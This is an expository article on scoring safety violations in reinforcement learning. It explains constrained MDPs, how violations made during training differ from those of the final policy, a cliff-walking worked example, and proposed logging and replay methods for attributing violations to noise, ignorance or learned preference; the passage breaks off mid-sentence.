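# Scoring safety violations in reinforcement learning: separating failures made while learning from the behaviour that is learned

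## What a safety violation is, and why agents commit them while learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the result. Nobody tells the agent which actions are right, so it has to try them to find out which bring the most reward in the long run, and some of the actions it tries do damage. A safety violation occurs, roughly, when the agent does something its designers have marked as unsafe. An agent learning by trial and error usually commits many violations early on.

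Researchers count these violations when they compare learning methods. But a single total for a training run combines the violations an agent commits before it has learned with those the trained agent will keep committing.

While an agent practises in a simulator, its accidents hurt nobody. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected that developers would have to move training into the real world, because simulators capture some things badly, above all human behaviour. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the test tasks released with that paper, describes a factory robot arm that flails at random at the start of training and may hit people working nearby.

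Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, such as a trip through a maze, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it. Because both the policy and the environment can involve chance, the same policy can earn different returns in different episodes. Learning methods therefore try to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all the episodes a policy could produce.

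Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, in case they turn out to be better. In the simplest method, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε (say 10%) it picks an available action at random. Methods that use neural networks often build the randomness into the policy. The network outputs a preferred action and a spread around it, and the agent samples its action from that distribution. Some methods also reward randomness, because an agent that settles on a policy too early tends to settle on a mediocre one.

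### Reward, cost and the limit

A designer could write safety into the reward by subtracting a penalty for every unsafe act, but, as Ray and colleagues point out, no one can check before training which penalty size will produce the desired level of safety. Achiam tried fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running round a circle of radius 10. Any position more than 3 units to either side of the centre line counted as unsafe. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot learned to earn reward but committed a huge number of violations. With a coefficient of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward.

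The usual remedy keeps two signals apart. The reward rates the task, and a separate cost marks unsafe steps, usually as 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. The designer then sets a limit on the cost and leaves the trade-off to the learning algorithm. This is the constrained Markov decision process, a formalism that goes back to work by Altman in 1999 ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action). In the version that Ray and colleagues used for their benchmark, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

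$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} c_t\Big] \le d$$

where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step t of an episode and d is the cost limit. With d = 25, an acceptable policy may take 25 unsafe steps per episode on average. A person chooses d, and the choice varies a great deal: the limits in Achiam's experiments run from 0.1, for a robot that should collect apples and avoid bombs, to 200, for a four-legged robot that presses buttons among obstacles.

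*CRAX* (2026), a recent benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, still describes a bound on expected cumulative cost as the most common approach in the field. It uses a discounted sum, in which later costs count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an unsafe act at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start, so a policy can meet a discounted limit and still do a lot of damage late in the episode.

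Some researchers object that constraints only move the difficulty, since someone still has to write the cost function and may leave out a hazard. Ray and colleagues reply that developers could learn cost functions from human judgements, as they already do with rewards, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" transfers between tasks more easily than a reward does. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't correct existing violation counts based on an incomplete cost function, which leave out every harm the designers forgot.

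### A step, an episode or a policy

Researchers use the word "violation" for different events. For example, suppose the limit on expected cost is 25 per episode, each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and an agent's four episodes have costs of 0, 0, 0 and 80. The agent has committed 80 violations if each unsafe step counts as one, but only one if each episode over the limit counts as one. If a violation means that the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, and the four episodes are typical, there are none, because the expected cost is 20.

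Each reading has a formal counterpart. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common kinds of constraint, including a limit on the expected total cost, a limit on the total cost that must hold in every episode with probability one, and a limit that must hold at every step. Which one fits depends on the hazard. In an example from *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an electric car must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Only its total consumption matters, so a cumulative limit fits. A speed limit must hold at every step, because driving slowly later does not make up for speeding earlier.

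A limit on expected cost also differs from a limit on the chance that anything goes wrong. Suppose the designer wants the probability of one or more unsafe steps in an episode to be at most some small δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) achieves this with a cumulative constraint that assigns a cost slightly below 1 to each unsafe step and a tiny negative cost to each safe one. Without discounting, these costs add up to the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so requiring the expected total to be at most zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that expected number, so it is also at most δ.

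A policy can meet a limit on the probability of a violation and still fail the cumulative constraint that is supposed to enforce that limit. For example, a policy that becomes unsafe in one episode out of a hundred, and then stays unsafe for 500 steps, meets a 1% probability limit but has an expected cost of 5, which fails the constraint. If the cumulative limit is d = 25, a policy may take an unsafe step in every episode and still comply.

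All of these constraints describe a single policy, but training produces a long series of slightly different policies. Ray and colleagues note that the formalism by itself gives no method for judging how well an agent kept to its limit during training. They found that some researchers counted how often an agent entered an undesired state over the whole of training, while others plotted the expected cost of successive policies and looked for spikes above the limit. An unsafe step is a smaller unit than a policy or a training run, and the only one with a definite cause, so violations are best explained one step at a time.

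### Why an agent takes an unsafe step

An unsafe step can come from noise, from ignorance or from what the agent has learned.

A noise violation happens when a random exploratory action, one that the current policy does not prefer, leads into danger. The preferred action is the one with the highest estimated value or, for a neural network that outputs the centre and spread of a distribution over actions, the action at the centre. The agent may have learned all about the hazard and still enter it, because the training procedure sometimes makes it act at random.

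An ignorance violation is an unsafe step that the current policy prefers because the agent has not yet learned of the hazard. More experience usually removes violations of this kind. The flailing robot arm shows both noise and ignorance, since at that stage the agent has hardly any preferences and acts almost entirely at random.

A learned violation is an unsafe step that the policy still prefers after training. Sometimes the agent never met the hazard in training. An agent that met the hazard often and learned that unsafe behaviour earned more reward is more troubling. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision, so if the fares are high enough, it earns more by driving recklessly. Achiam's robot with the penalty of 1 had learned something similar.

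In practice, telling these causes apart requires a training log that records more than the cost, but in a small enough example one can work them out by hand.

### The cliff

Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking* is a software version of an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns, and moves up, down, left or right to reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Each move loses one point, except that a move into the cliff loses 100 points and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. The example has no separate cost signal, but one is easy to add by recording a cost of 1 for each fall.

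The textbook compares two learning methods on this grid, Q-learning and Sarsa, both with 10% random actions. Each method estimates the value of every move in every cell. After each step, it updates its estimate for the move just made, using the reward received plus the estimated value of a move in the new cell. Q-learning uses the move with the highest estimated value there, while Sarsa uses the move the agent actually makes next, even if that move is random.

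Q-learning learns the shortest route, which goes one step up, eleven to the right along the edge of the cliff, and one step down. On eleven of these 13 moves, the agent starts next to the cliff, either in the start cell or in one of the ten cells above the drop. It takes a random action 10% of the time, with all four moves equally likely, so it has a 2.5% chance of falling at each of those eleven steps. The chance of crossing without a fall is 0.975 to the power of 11, or about 76%, so about 24% of first passes end in the cliff, though random detours change the figure a little. The same policy never falls when it takes no random actions.

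Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Its estimates include the falls that random actions cause, so each step along the edge has an expected loss of about 2.5 points, or 25 points over the ten cells above the drop. A route along the top row takes only four extra moves.

The textbook reports that Q-learning collects less reward per episode than Sarsa during training, even though it has learned the values of the optimal policy, and that both methods would reach the optimal policy if the randomness were gradually reduced to zero. Simple arithmetic converts the difference in reward into a number of falls, assuming that each agent follows its final route throughout 500 episodes, that Sarsa's route runs along the top row, and that random detours can be ignored.

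| | Q-learning, along the edge | Sarsa, along the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from start to goal | 13 | 17 |
| Steps on which one random move causes a fall | 11 | 1 |
| First passes that end in a fall | about 24% | about 2.5% |
| Falls in 500 episodes with 10% random actions | about 160 | about 13 |
| Falls without random actions | 0 | 0 |

Sarsa falls far less often than Q-learning during training, but when the randomness is removed from their policies, the two are equally safe and Q-learning is quicker.

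The falls in the table are all noise violations. Ignorance adds few more. Suppose the estimates all start at zero and each correction moves an estimate halfway towards the new evidence. Every move the agent has tried has lost it at least a point, so untried moves look better, and the agent will at first prefer to step off the cliff. One fall drops the estimate for that move to −50 or lower, well below the alternatives, and Q-learning never prefers the move again. Only eleven moves on the grid lead into the cliff, so ignorance can cause at most eleven falls, compared with about 160 from noise.

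The original grid produces no learned violations, but small changes would produce them. The Farama version has an optional slippery setting in which the agent sometimes slides sideways from the direction it chose. A policy that kept to the edge under that setting would keep falling even without exploratory actions, and those falls would count as learned violations. Another change is to let the agent keep walking across the cliff cells instead of returning it to the start, with a penalty of 1.1 points for each cell. The straight line to the goal then loses 12 points and the edge path loses 13, so a method that maximises reward will learn to walk through ten unsafe cells in every episode.

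An agent on this last grid might keep to the upper rows for 483 episodes and discover the crossing in the final 17. Random slips aside, it would take 170 unsafe steps. The Q-learning agent on the original grid takes about as many over 500 episodes, with about 160 falls from noise and up to eleven from ignorance. The totals can't be used to tell the two agents apart, even though, once training stops and the random actions are switched off, the Q-learning agent never falls again and the other takes ten unsafe steps on every trip.

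## Deciding which question the score must answer

If every unsafe step damaged a robot, the two cliff agents would have caused about the same amount of damage while learning. Someone choosing one to deploy would still prefer the Q-learning agent.

Readers of a safety score may want to know how much harm training caused, how safe the resulting policy is, or how fast the agent learned to avoid the hazard. The answers differ across the three invented runs below. Each run has ten equal blocks of 1,000-step episodes, and the cost limit d is 25 per episode.

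| Run | Mean episode cost, block by block | Average over the run | Last block | Stays within the limit from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200, 100, 50, 20, then 10 six times | 43 | 10 | block 4 |
| B | 40 throughout | 40 | 40 | never |
| C | 0 and 50 alternating, starting at 0 | 25 | 50 | never |

The agent in run A did the most harm during training, but it ended with the safest policy and was the only one that learned to stay within the limit. The agent in run C did the least harm during training and ended with the least safe policy, though its final cost would have been 0 if training had stopped one block earlier.

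### Who needs which answer

The people who bear the damage while the agent practises, such as the robot's owner and anyone working near it, need to know how much harm training did. A score from separate test runs would mislead them. Developers often pause training, run the current policy without its random actions and record its safety violations. Once the Q-learning agent had found its route along the edge, it would score zero in every such test, despite its falls in training.

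Whoever approves a policy for use needs to know how safe that policy is. The training average is misleading here because it ranks run B slightly ahead of run A. If costs stay at their last-block level, B's policy will take four times as many unsafe steps per episode as A's.

The speed of learning matters to engineers who must retrain the agent, for example in every new factory. A score for the final policy is the same whether the agent came within the limit in block 4 or block 9. The training average does not distinguish slow learning from severe early accidents. An agent with a cost of 400 in the first block and 10 in each of the other nine would average 49, which is worse than run A's average, even though the agent learned sooner.

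*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to measuring speed. It records the percentage of policies observed during training that were safe, and compares how quickly different methods recover from an unsafe start. Its own method and an older one, constrained policy optimization, reached a safe policy much faster than a primal-dual method, which adjusts a penalty on cost during training. The percentage of safe policies is still a poor measure of harm, since a policy just over the limit counts the same as one far above it.

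### Whether to count training violations at all

Ray and colleagues recommend scoring safety during exploration as a form of regret, the loss an agent accumulates over a whole run. They want this score to cover all the agent's actual experience, not only its behaviour in separate tests. They reason that a lower average cost means fewer unsafe things happened, and that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk.

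Ray and colleagues' benchmark runs in a simulator, so the reason to count violations during training must be that they stand in for those the same learning method would commit on a real machine. If training moves into the real world, as they expected, researchers who have ranked methods only by their final policies won't know which ones are safe to train there.

Ray and colleagues use the final-policy score but argue that it isn't enough on its own. They report the reward and cost of the final policy as well as the average cost over training, and they rank every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that stays within it.

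Researchers who report only the final policy can fairly reply that failures during simulated training do no real harm. Ray and colleagues concede part of this when they write that exploration in a simulator is "usually not concerning". Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give two reasons for training in simulation. The learner can try unsafe policies with no real risk, whereas in the real environment it would have to visit harmful states to learn to avoid them. Simulated experience is also often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster.

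*SPoRt* (2025) presents a way to adapt an existing policy to a new task while keeping it safe. The starting policy was trained with a conventional method and committed several violations during training. The paper explicitly disregards these violations because only the final policy and its potential violations matter for the results.

Simulated training may also be nothing like how anyone would train a real machine. Each run in *CRAX* takes 500 million steps. A physical robot taking 20 steps a second would need more than nine months for a single run, and the benchmark repeats each run ten times. Nobody is likely to train a robot that way, so the number of simulated accidents predicts the number of real ones poorly. The benchmark's main results therefore compare methods by the reward and cost of the final policy, averaged over 128 test episodes.

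Counting training violations can also favour the wrong method. In the experiments in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), giving safety more priority reduced failures during learning but also lowered every agent's final task performance. If the failures happened in a simulator and only the learned policy will be used, a score that penalises them favours cautious learners with worse policies. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, add that some unsafe steps are useful. An agent that briefly crosses the edge of a forbidden zone learns where the edge is, while one that wanders deep inside learns less and does more harm.

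How to settle the disagreement depends on whether anyone will run the learning method itself where its violations do damage. Violations during training matter little if only the finished policy leaves the simulator. But if the method will also run on real machines, its record in the simulator is some of the best evidence available before the first real accident. Benchmark designers can't know in advance how people will use the methods they rank, which is a good reason to report scores for both training and the finished policy. *CRAX* does so in part, with an appendix on violations during training and on how quickly each method reaches its performance.

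### Hardware, simulation and learning in use

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, give two reasons to train a robot on real hardware. A policy trained in a simulator needs extensive engineering before it works on a real robot, and for some tasks nobody can build an accurate simulator. Their demonstration is a robot that plays air hockey. They also warn that uncontrolled exploration can cause catastrophic damage to the robot or its surroundings.

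Ray and colleagues are clearly right here, because a score for the final policy alone would leave out every collision during training. The total should also include collisions in test runs, since they break the same robot. The final policy still needs its own score because the robot will keep working after training ends.

When a policy is trained in simulation and then deployed, only the learned policy can hurt anyone, so the final-policy score fits, provided it applies to the deployment environment. *SPiDR* (2025) tested policies in a different simulator from the one used for training. In a car-racing task where the training simulator did not capture everything relevant in the test environment, only the paper's own method kept within the constraint. The other methods' scores from the training simulator would have been no evidence that they were safe in the test environment.

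Safety can also carry over from simulation to a real robot. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot's task completion rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in 500 real trials, but its safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. If the safety rate counts whole trials, about four of the 500 were unsafe. With so few events, the true rate of unsafe trials could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%, so the experiment rules out a large loss of safety but not a doubling of the risk.

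Tangri and Calliess propose a way to score a policy for the real environment before it acts there, using episodes recorded while an older, safe policy was in real use. For each recorded step, they divide the new policy's probability of taking the actions up to that point by the old policy's, and multiply the step's cost by this ratio. If the new policy was twice as likely to take those actions, the cost counts double. The average of these adjusted costs estimates the new policy's expected cost, and the developer deploys the policy only if an upper confidence bound on that expected cost is within the limit.

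An inaccurate simulator means the test needs more real data, but it doesn't weaken the test's guarantee. The guarantee depends on the ratios staying below a known maximum. If they exceed it, the method cuts them off at the maximum, which can make the policy look safer than it is. The calculation doesn't use the violations that occurred in the simulator while the new policy was being trained.

**A system that keeps learning in use.** Ray and colleagues mention recommender systems, which should not expose users to harmful or extremist content. If such a system learns from its users' reactions, its exploration affects real people and there is no final policy to test. Any score for its policy describes one moment, and run C shows how much the choice of moment can matter. Answering the harm question therefore requires a running total of violations. The speed question also matters, because the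 system has to relearn whenever its users or surroundings change.

Each new version also needs a safety test, and the chance of a mistake grows with the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe policy, the chances add up to 100% after 20 tests, and there is no combined guarantee left. In Tangri and Calliess's simplest scheme, the developer sets a total allowance, say 5%, and gives half of it to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third and so on. These fractions add up to one, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays at or below 5% however many updates follow. But later tests become stricter and need more data. Their full method reduces this problem by reusing data after a failed test and passing on the allowance of a successful one.

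### Less regret while learning, more regret at the end

A result about a simpler learning problem gives some reason to doubt that a single method can do best on every question, causing little harm in training and still producing the safest policy.

In a multi-armed bandit, a learner chooses repeatedly among several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm pays a random reward with a fixed average that the learner doesn't know. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, let the learner try arms for n rounds and then recommend one. They measure two kinds of regret:

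$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}\right), \qquad r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}$$

Here μ* is the average reward of the best arm, $I_t$ is the arm the learner tries in round t, and $J_n$ is the arm it recommends at the end. The cumulative regret $R_n$ is the learner's total loss while trying arms, and the simple regret $r_n$ is the loss from the final recommendation alone.

Suppose three treatments cure 60%, 50% and 30% of patients, and a trial gives them to 70, 20 and 10 people. The trial loses two expected cures on the second treatment and three on the third compared with giving everyone the best treatment, so the cumulative regret is 5. If the doctors then recommend the second treatment, the simple regret is 0.1 per future patient.

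Bubeck and colleagues use two examples to show when each kind of regret matters. In a trial for a severe disease, the participants are ill and need the cure, so cumulative regret matters. With a cosmetic cream, the company tests several formulas before selling one, so only the regret of the product it sells counts. The robot learning on hardware resembles the disease trial, and the policy trained in simulation resembles the cream.

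Their main theorem says that a learner which guarantees low cumulative regret can't also guarantee very low simple regret. Suppose that, whatever the arms, the expected cumulative regret grows no faster than some function ε(n), up to a constant factor. Then for any three or more arms that pay either 0 or 1, with different chances of paying and none certain to pay, the arms can stand in an order for which

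$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)}$$

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, and D is a constant that doesn't depend on n. The condition about order excludes lucky learners, such as one that always picks the first arm when the first arm happens to be best. The smaller ε(n) is, the larger the right-hand side.

A learner with low regret soon stops trying arms that look bad. If the best arm gives no reward the first few times, the learner can't tell whether it was unlucky or the arm is worthless, in which case every further try would be a loss. To keep regret low in either case, it has to give up on the arm quickly, so it never finds out that it was unlucky. Stopping early makes this mistake much more likely: an arm that gives a reward half the time will give none in ten tries about once in a thousand cases, but none in fifty tries only about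 once in 10¹⁵. In the proof, the worst arm also gives no reward, so the records of the best and worst arms look the same and no rule for choosing the final recommendation can tell them apart.

The best achievable cumulative regret grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, n, and a learner that achieves it can reduce its simple regret no faster than a power of n. A learner that tries all the arms equally often has a much higher cumulative regret, but its simple regret falls exponentially. Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2021), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, later proved that, for a fixed number of rounds, no algorithm can be optimal at both minimizing regret and identifying the best arm.

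Bubeck and colleagues say that the theorem should be read as a result for large numbers of rounds only. In their simulations with 20 arms, a low-regret strategy gave better recommendations than equal sampling at moderate numbers of rounds, because equal sampling spent most of its rounds on poor arms. So a learner that causes less loss in training may also make the better final choice if training is short.

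The theorem is also about reward, so applying it to safety violations is only an analogy. A bandit learner can find out that an arm is bad only by trying it and losing reward, but a robot with a camera may be able to recognise a cliff without falling off it. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) supports this objection with a proof. If the agent starts with a policy known to be safe, and the constraint leaves some slack, it can keep to its limit in every episode of exploration and still learn nearly as efficiently as an unconstrained agent. The limit is on expected cost, so the result allows some unsafe steps. The paper also notes that an agent with no prior information can't be sure of avoiding violations.

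The analogy fits better for agents that start from scratch and keep no record of past experience. Ray and colleagues point out that such agents have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. For these agents at least, a low count of training violations may mean that the agent knows little about the hazard, and only a separate test of the learned policy can show whether that is so.

| Situation | Question | Type of score |
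|---|---|---|
| A robot learns on real hardware | How much harm did training do? | Total or average cost over every real step, including test runs |
| A policy learns in a simulator and then goes into use | How safe is the learned policy? | Cost of the fixed policy, measured or estimated for the environment of use |
| A system keeps learning in use | How much harm is it doing, and is each new version safe? | Running total of cost, plus a safety test before each update |
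| Engineers will retrain the agent for each new site | How fast does it learn to avoid the hazard? | Training steps until the cost comes within the limit and stays there |
| Researchers use a simulator to choose a method for training on hardware | How much harm would training do, and how safe would the result be? | Cost over the whole training run, reported beside the cost of the learned policy |

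## Recording violations so that their causes can be told apart

Each of these scores is computed from recorded costs, and an unsafe step adds 1 to the record whether noise, ignorance or a learned preference caused it. An evaluator who wants to know the cause has to collect evidence during training, because the agent overwrites its policy thousands of times and nobody can work out afterwards what an overwritten policy would have done.

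### What to log at every step

| Entry | Why the evaluator needs it |
|---|---|
| Episode, step and phase of training | Separates warm-up steps, when no policy is acting, from the rest |
| Cost and severity | Keeps a scratch apart from a collision |
| Full state of the simulator | Allows a return to the moment before the violation |
| Action taken | Shows what the environment responded to |
| Action the policy prefers, without randomness | Shows how far exploration changed the action |
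| Checkpoint (the policy at that moment) | Allows replays with the policy that was acting |
| Any intervention by a safety filter, with the action it replaced | Separates attempted violations from completed ones |
| Whether the episode ended, and why | Shows when an early ending has capped the cost |

Severity needs its own entry because most of the violations in a count can be minor. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a simulated car and logged every update to its value estimates, labelling any safety event. In the last 1,200 episodes, 75,614 of 344,627 updates were labelled. A collision or a departure from the road ended the episode, so at most 1,200 of the labelled events were of these kinds. At least 98% were therefore minor, such as a corner of the car entering the oncoming lane.

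Sometimes people have only labelled whole episodes as safe or unsafe, so individual steps have no recorded cost. *TraCeS* (2025) presents a way to estimate from such labels how much each step contributed to the violation. The estimator takes time to stabilise, so its attributions are probably least reliable early in training, when violations are most common.

The saved state must include everything the simulator needs to resume, such as velocities and the positions of other vehicles, and the agent's observations usually don't include all of it. Saving the full state at each of ten million steps would take a lot of space, so the training program can hold the latest hundred states in memory and write them to disk, along with the current policy, only when a violation occurs.

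### Assigning a cause by replay

The following procedure is a proposal, because no published study seems to have identified the causes of training violations by replaying them from the states in which they began.

1. Pick a random sample of violations, perhaps a few hundred, and restore the simulator to the state just before each one.
2. Run the checkpoint from that state many times with its exploratory randomness on. Call the share of replays that end in a violation $p_{\text{train}}$.
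3. Run the same checkpoint from the same state without its randomness, to get $p_{\text{pref}}$.
4. Run the final policy from the same state, also without randomness, to get $p_{\text{final}}$.

If the violation disappears in step 3, noise caused it. If it persists in step 3 but disappears in step 4, the cause was ignorance, and if it persists in both, it is a learned violation. When the environment involves chance, the rates usually fall somewhere between 0 and 100%, so each violation has to be divided:

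$$\text{noise} = \frac{p_{\text{train}} - p_{\text{pref}}}{p_{\text{train}}}, \qquad \text{ignorance} = \frac{p_{\text{pref}} - p_{\text{final}}}{p_{\text{train}}}, \qquad \text{learned} = \frac{p_{\text{final}}}{p_{\text{train}}}$$

The three shares always add up to one.

The rates can be worked out exactly for the cliff grid with its 10% of random moves. On the slippery version, suppose that 80% of moves go in the chosen direction and 10% slide to each side. An agent that prefers to walk along the edge then falls on 10% of its preferred moves there and 25% of its random ones, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 25% = 11.5%.

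| Fall | $p_{\text{train}}$ | $p_{\text{pref}}$ | $p_{\text{final}}$ | Noise | Ignorance | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry grid, agent prefers the edge path | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Dry grid, early on, agent prefers to step off the cliff | 92.5% | 100% | 0% | −8% | 108% | 0% |
| Slippery grid, agent prefers the edge path, final policy moves away from it | 11.5% | 10% | 0% | 13% | 87% | 0% |
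| Slippery grid, agent and final policy both prefer the edge path | 11.5% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 0% | 87% |

The negative share in the second row is correct. When the agent's preferred action is to step off the cliff, a random move sometimes prevents it, so noise made that fall slightly less likely.

Dividing by $p_{\text{train}}$ makes the shares add up correctly over a whole run. Dangerous states produce more violations and so appear more often in the sample, and the division corrects for this. For example, if the agent in the last row falls 230 times at a rate of 11.5%, it must have made about 2,000 moves along the edge. If it had always taken its preferred move in those same cells, it would have fallen about 200 times, or 87% of the total, so noise accounts for the other 30 falls. Negative shares should stay in the sum, because setting them to zero would inflate the total for noise.

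Detecting a small difference between policies takes many replays. With 1,000 replays of each policy, the difference between 11.5% and 10% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the difference. With 10,000 replays, the standard error is about 0.4 points. On the dry grid, one replay is enough once the random moves are off, because nothing else there is random.

A simpler method is to mark each random action in the log and attribute to noise any violation that follows one. This works for an agent that either takes its preferred action or picks one at random. A robot that samples every action from a distribution adds some noise at every step, so every action would be marked.

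The closest published work, *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), examines which controller was acting. Its agent switches from a goal-seeking policy to a safety policy when it detects danger. In one setting of a task of balancing a pole on a cart, every stored episode that ended in a mistake did so with the safety policy in control. The agent had detected the danger but switched too late. None of the three causes fits such a failure well, which is another reason to log interventions.

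Irfan and colleagues rebuild the car's table of value estimates from the log of updates, without rerunning the environment. They leave out certain bad experiences and check which decisions change. In one case, a road departure in training episode 435 had lowered the estimated value of accelerating straight ahead from 41.65 to 32.53. Without that experience, the agent would have chosen to accelerate. An evaluator could use the same method to find the accident that taught an agent about a hazard, though the method is exact only for agents that keep their estimates in a table.

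### Where replay gives the wrong answer

**The dangerous choice may come well before the violation.** One step before a collision, a car that is going too fast may be unable to avoid it. From that state, all three rates are 100%, and the procedure classifies the violation as learned even if the final policy would have slowed down long before. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) gives an example of a delayed violation, using a simulated running robot whose constraint depends on its position. None of the simulated futures that the method selected as likely violations broke the constraint at the first step, but 83% did by the last.

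The remedy is to repeat the replays from further back, say 5, 20 and 50 steps before the violation, and look for the point where the policies' violation rates begin to differ. Each replay should run until at least the time of the original violation.

Replays put the final policy in states it might not reach by itself. If it crashes from one of them, the procedure counts a learned violation that may never happen in use. Irfan and colleagues found 140 cases in which an altered policy had failed and the trained agent would have acted differently shortly before the failure. The trained agent passed through the state in question on its own successful drives in only 38 of these cases. If replays classify a large share of violations as learned, that result therefore needs to be confirmed by testing the finished policy from its normal starting points.

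The classification also depends on when training stops. In run C, where the mean episode cost alternates between 0 and 50, a violation that the last policy repeats counts as learned, but it would probably have counted as ignorance if training had ended one block earlier. Replaying several late checkpoints shows whether the classification is stable.

**The simulator can't return to the state.** A real robot can't be put back in exactly the same state, and some simulators don't save everything that matters. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which presents a training method for software-engineering agents, lists reliable state restoration among its requirements and notes that averaging many replays generally can't remove a systematic shift. If the restored road always has slightly more grip than the original, a million replays will give a precise but wrong rate.

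Without replays, the evaluator can still compare the action taken with the preferred one. A large gap just before a violation suggests that noise caused it, but doesn't prove that the preferred action would have been safe.

Some policies are meant to stay random after training, and removing their randomness creates a policy that nobody intends to run. Suppose a robot passes a pillar on the left half the time and on the right half the time. The action at the centre of that distribution is straight ahead, so a replay without randomness hits the pillar every time, although the real policy never does. The comparison should remove only the randomness that the developer will switch off after training.

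### Warm-up steps and episodes that end early

Many algorithms that learn from a stored memory of past steps begin with a warm-up phase, which fills the memory with random actions. In the experiments by Eckel and colleagues, these algorithms took 5,000 random steps in runs of 1 million steps and 50,000 in runs of 10 million. The other algorithms had no warm-up. Violations during warm-up depend on the environment and the length of the phase, not on how the agent learns. The log should mark them so that evaluators can report them separately. If the robot is real, they still count toward the total harm.

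Warm-up steps often account for only a small share of the unsafe steps in a long run. In one navigation task, an algorithm with a warm-up phase was unsafe on 6% of its 10 million steps, or about 600,000 steps. Even if all 50,000 of its warm-up steps had been unsafe, they would have made up about 8% of that total. They could make up most of the total in a short run, or for an algorithm that is almost safe after warm-up.

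Ending an episode at the first violation has a larger effect, because the episode's total cost can then never exceed 1. An agent that crashes in every episode would still meet a limit of 25 per episode. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, tested highway driving under this rule, with episodes of up to 400 steps, and also reported the cost per step and the number of steps survived.

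| Dense traffic, 1,000 episodes | Episodes with a collision or road exit | Steps survived | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 78.8% | 139 | 0.0057 |
| Planner guided by a learned policy (SRMPC) | 35.3% | 305 | 0.0012 |

The conventional planner crashes about twice as often per episode as the guided one, but nearly five times as often per step because it also crashes sooner.

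Cost per episode can also mislead when episodes end early for other reasons. Eckel and colleagues trained a one-legged hopping robot under a speed limit, in a task that allows early termination. Early in training, one algorithm had a lower cost per episode than another, but its episodes were much shorter. It looked worse than the other algorithm when they measured the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as a share of the episode.

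### Attempted and completed violations

A safety filter checks the action a policy proposes and replaces it if it looks dangerous. If the log records only the violations that happened, an agent that has learned to avoid a hazard looks the same as one that heads for it at every step and is always stopped. Evaluators need separate counts of the violations that happened and those that would have happened without the filter.

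The point at which the filter operates also matters. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) studies tutoring systems that keep students busy without teaching them much. In its simplest simulation, each episode is a single choice. An unsafe action earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, while a safe action that advances learning earns 0.6 and has a cost of 0. Training ran for 20,000 episodes with each of ten random seeds.

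Without constraints, the agent learned to choose the unsafe action 99.9% of the time and violated the constraint in nearly every episode. Another agent trained identically, with the same violations, but had a filter that blocked unsafe actions only during evaluation. With the filter on, it earned 0.0005 per episode, because it had learned to choose the blocked action almost every time. Olukola and Rahimi's method, which builds the constraint into training, earned 0.600 and violated the constraint in 0.07% of the last 1,000 episodes.

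Their results table lists zero violations for the filtered agent in a row labelled as training, which contradicts the text. The zero presumably comes from evaluation. Replaying the filtered agent's training violations without randomness or the filter would show that they were learned, because the unsafe action earns more reward and the policy still favours it at the end of training.

When a filter also operates during training, it can block violations without teaching the agent to avoid them. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, explain that when a filter replaces an action, what happens next no longer depends on what the policy proposed. Several different unsafe proposals can lead to the same result, so the agent can't learn which was worse. Their method, AutoSafe, blends the two actions instead:

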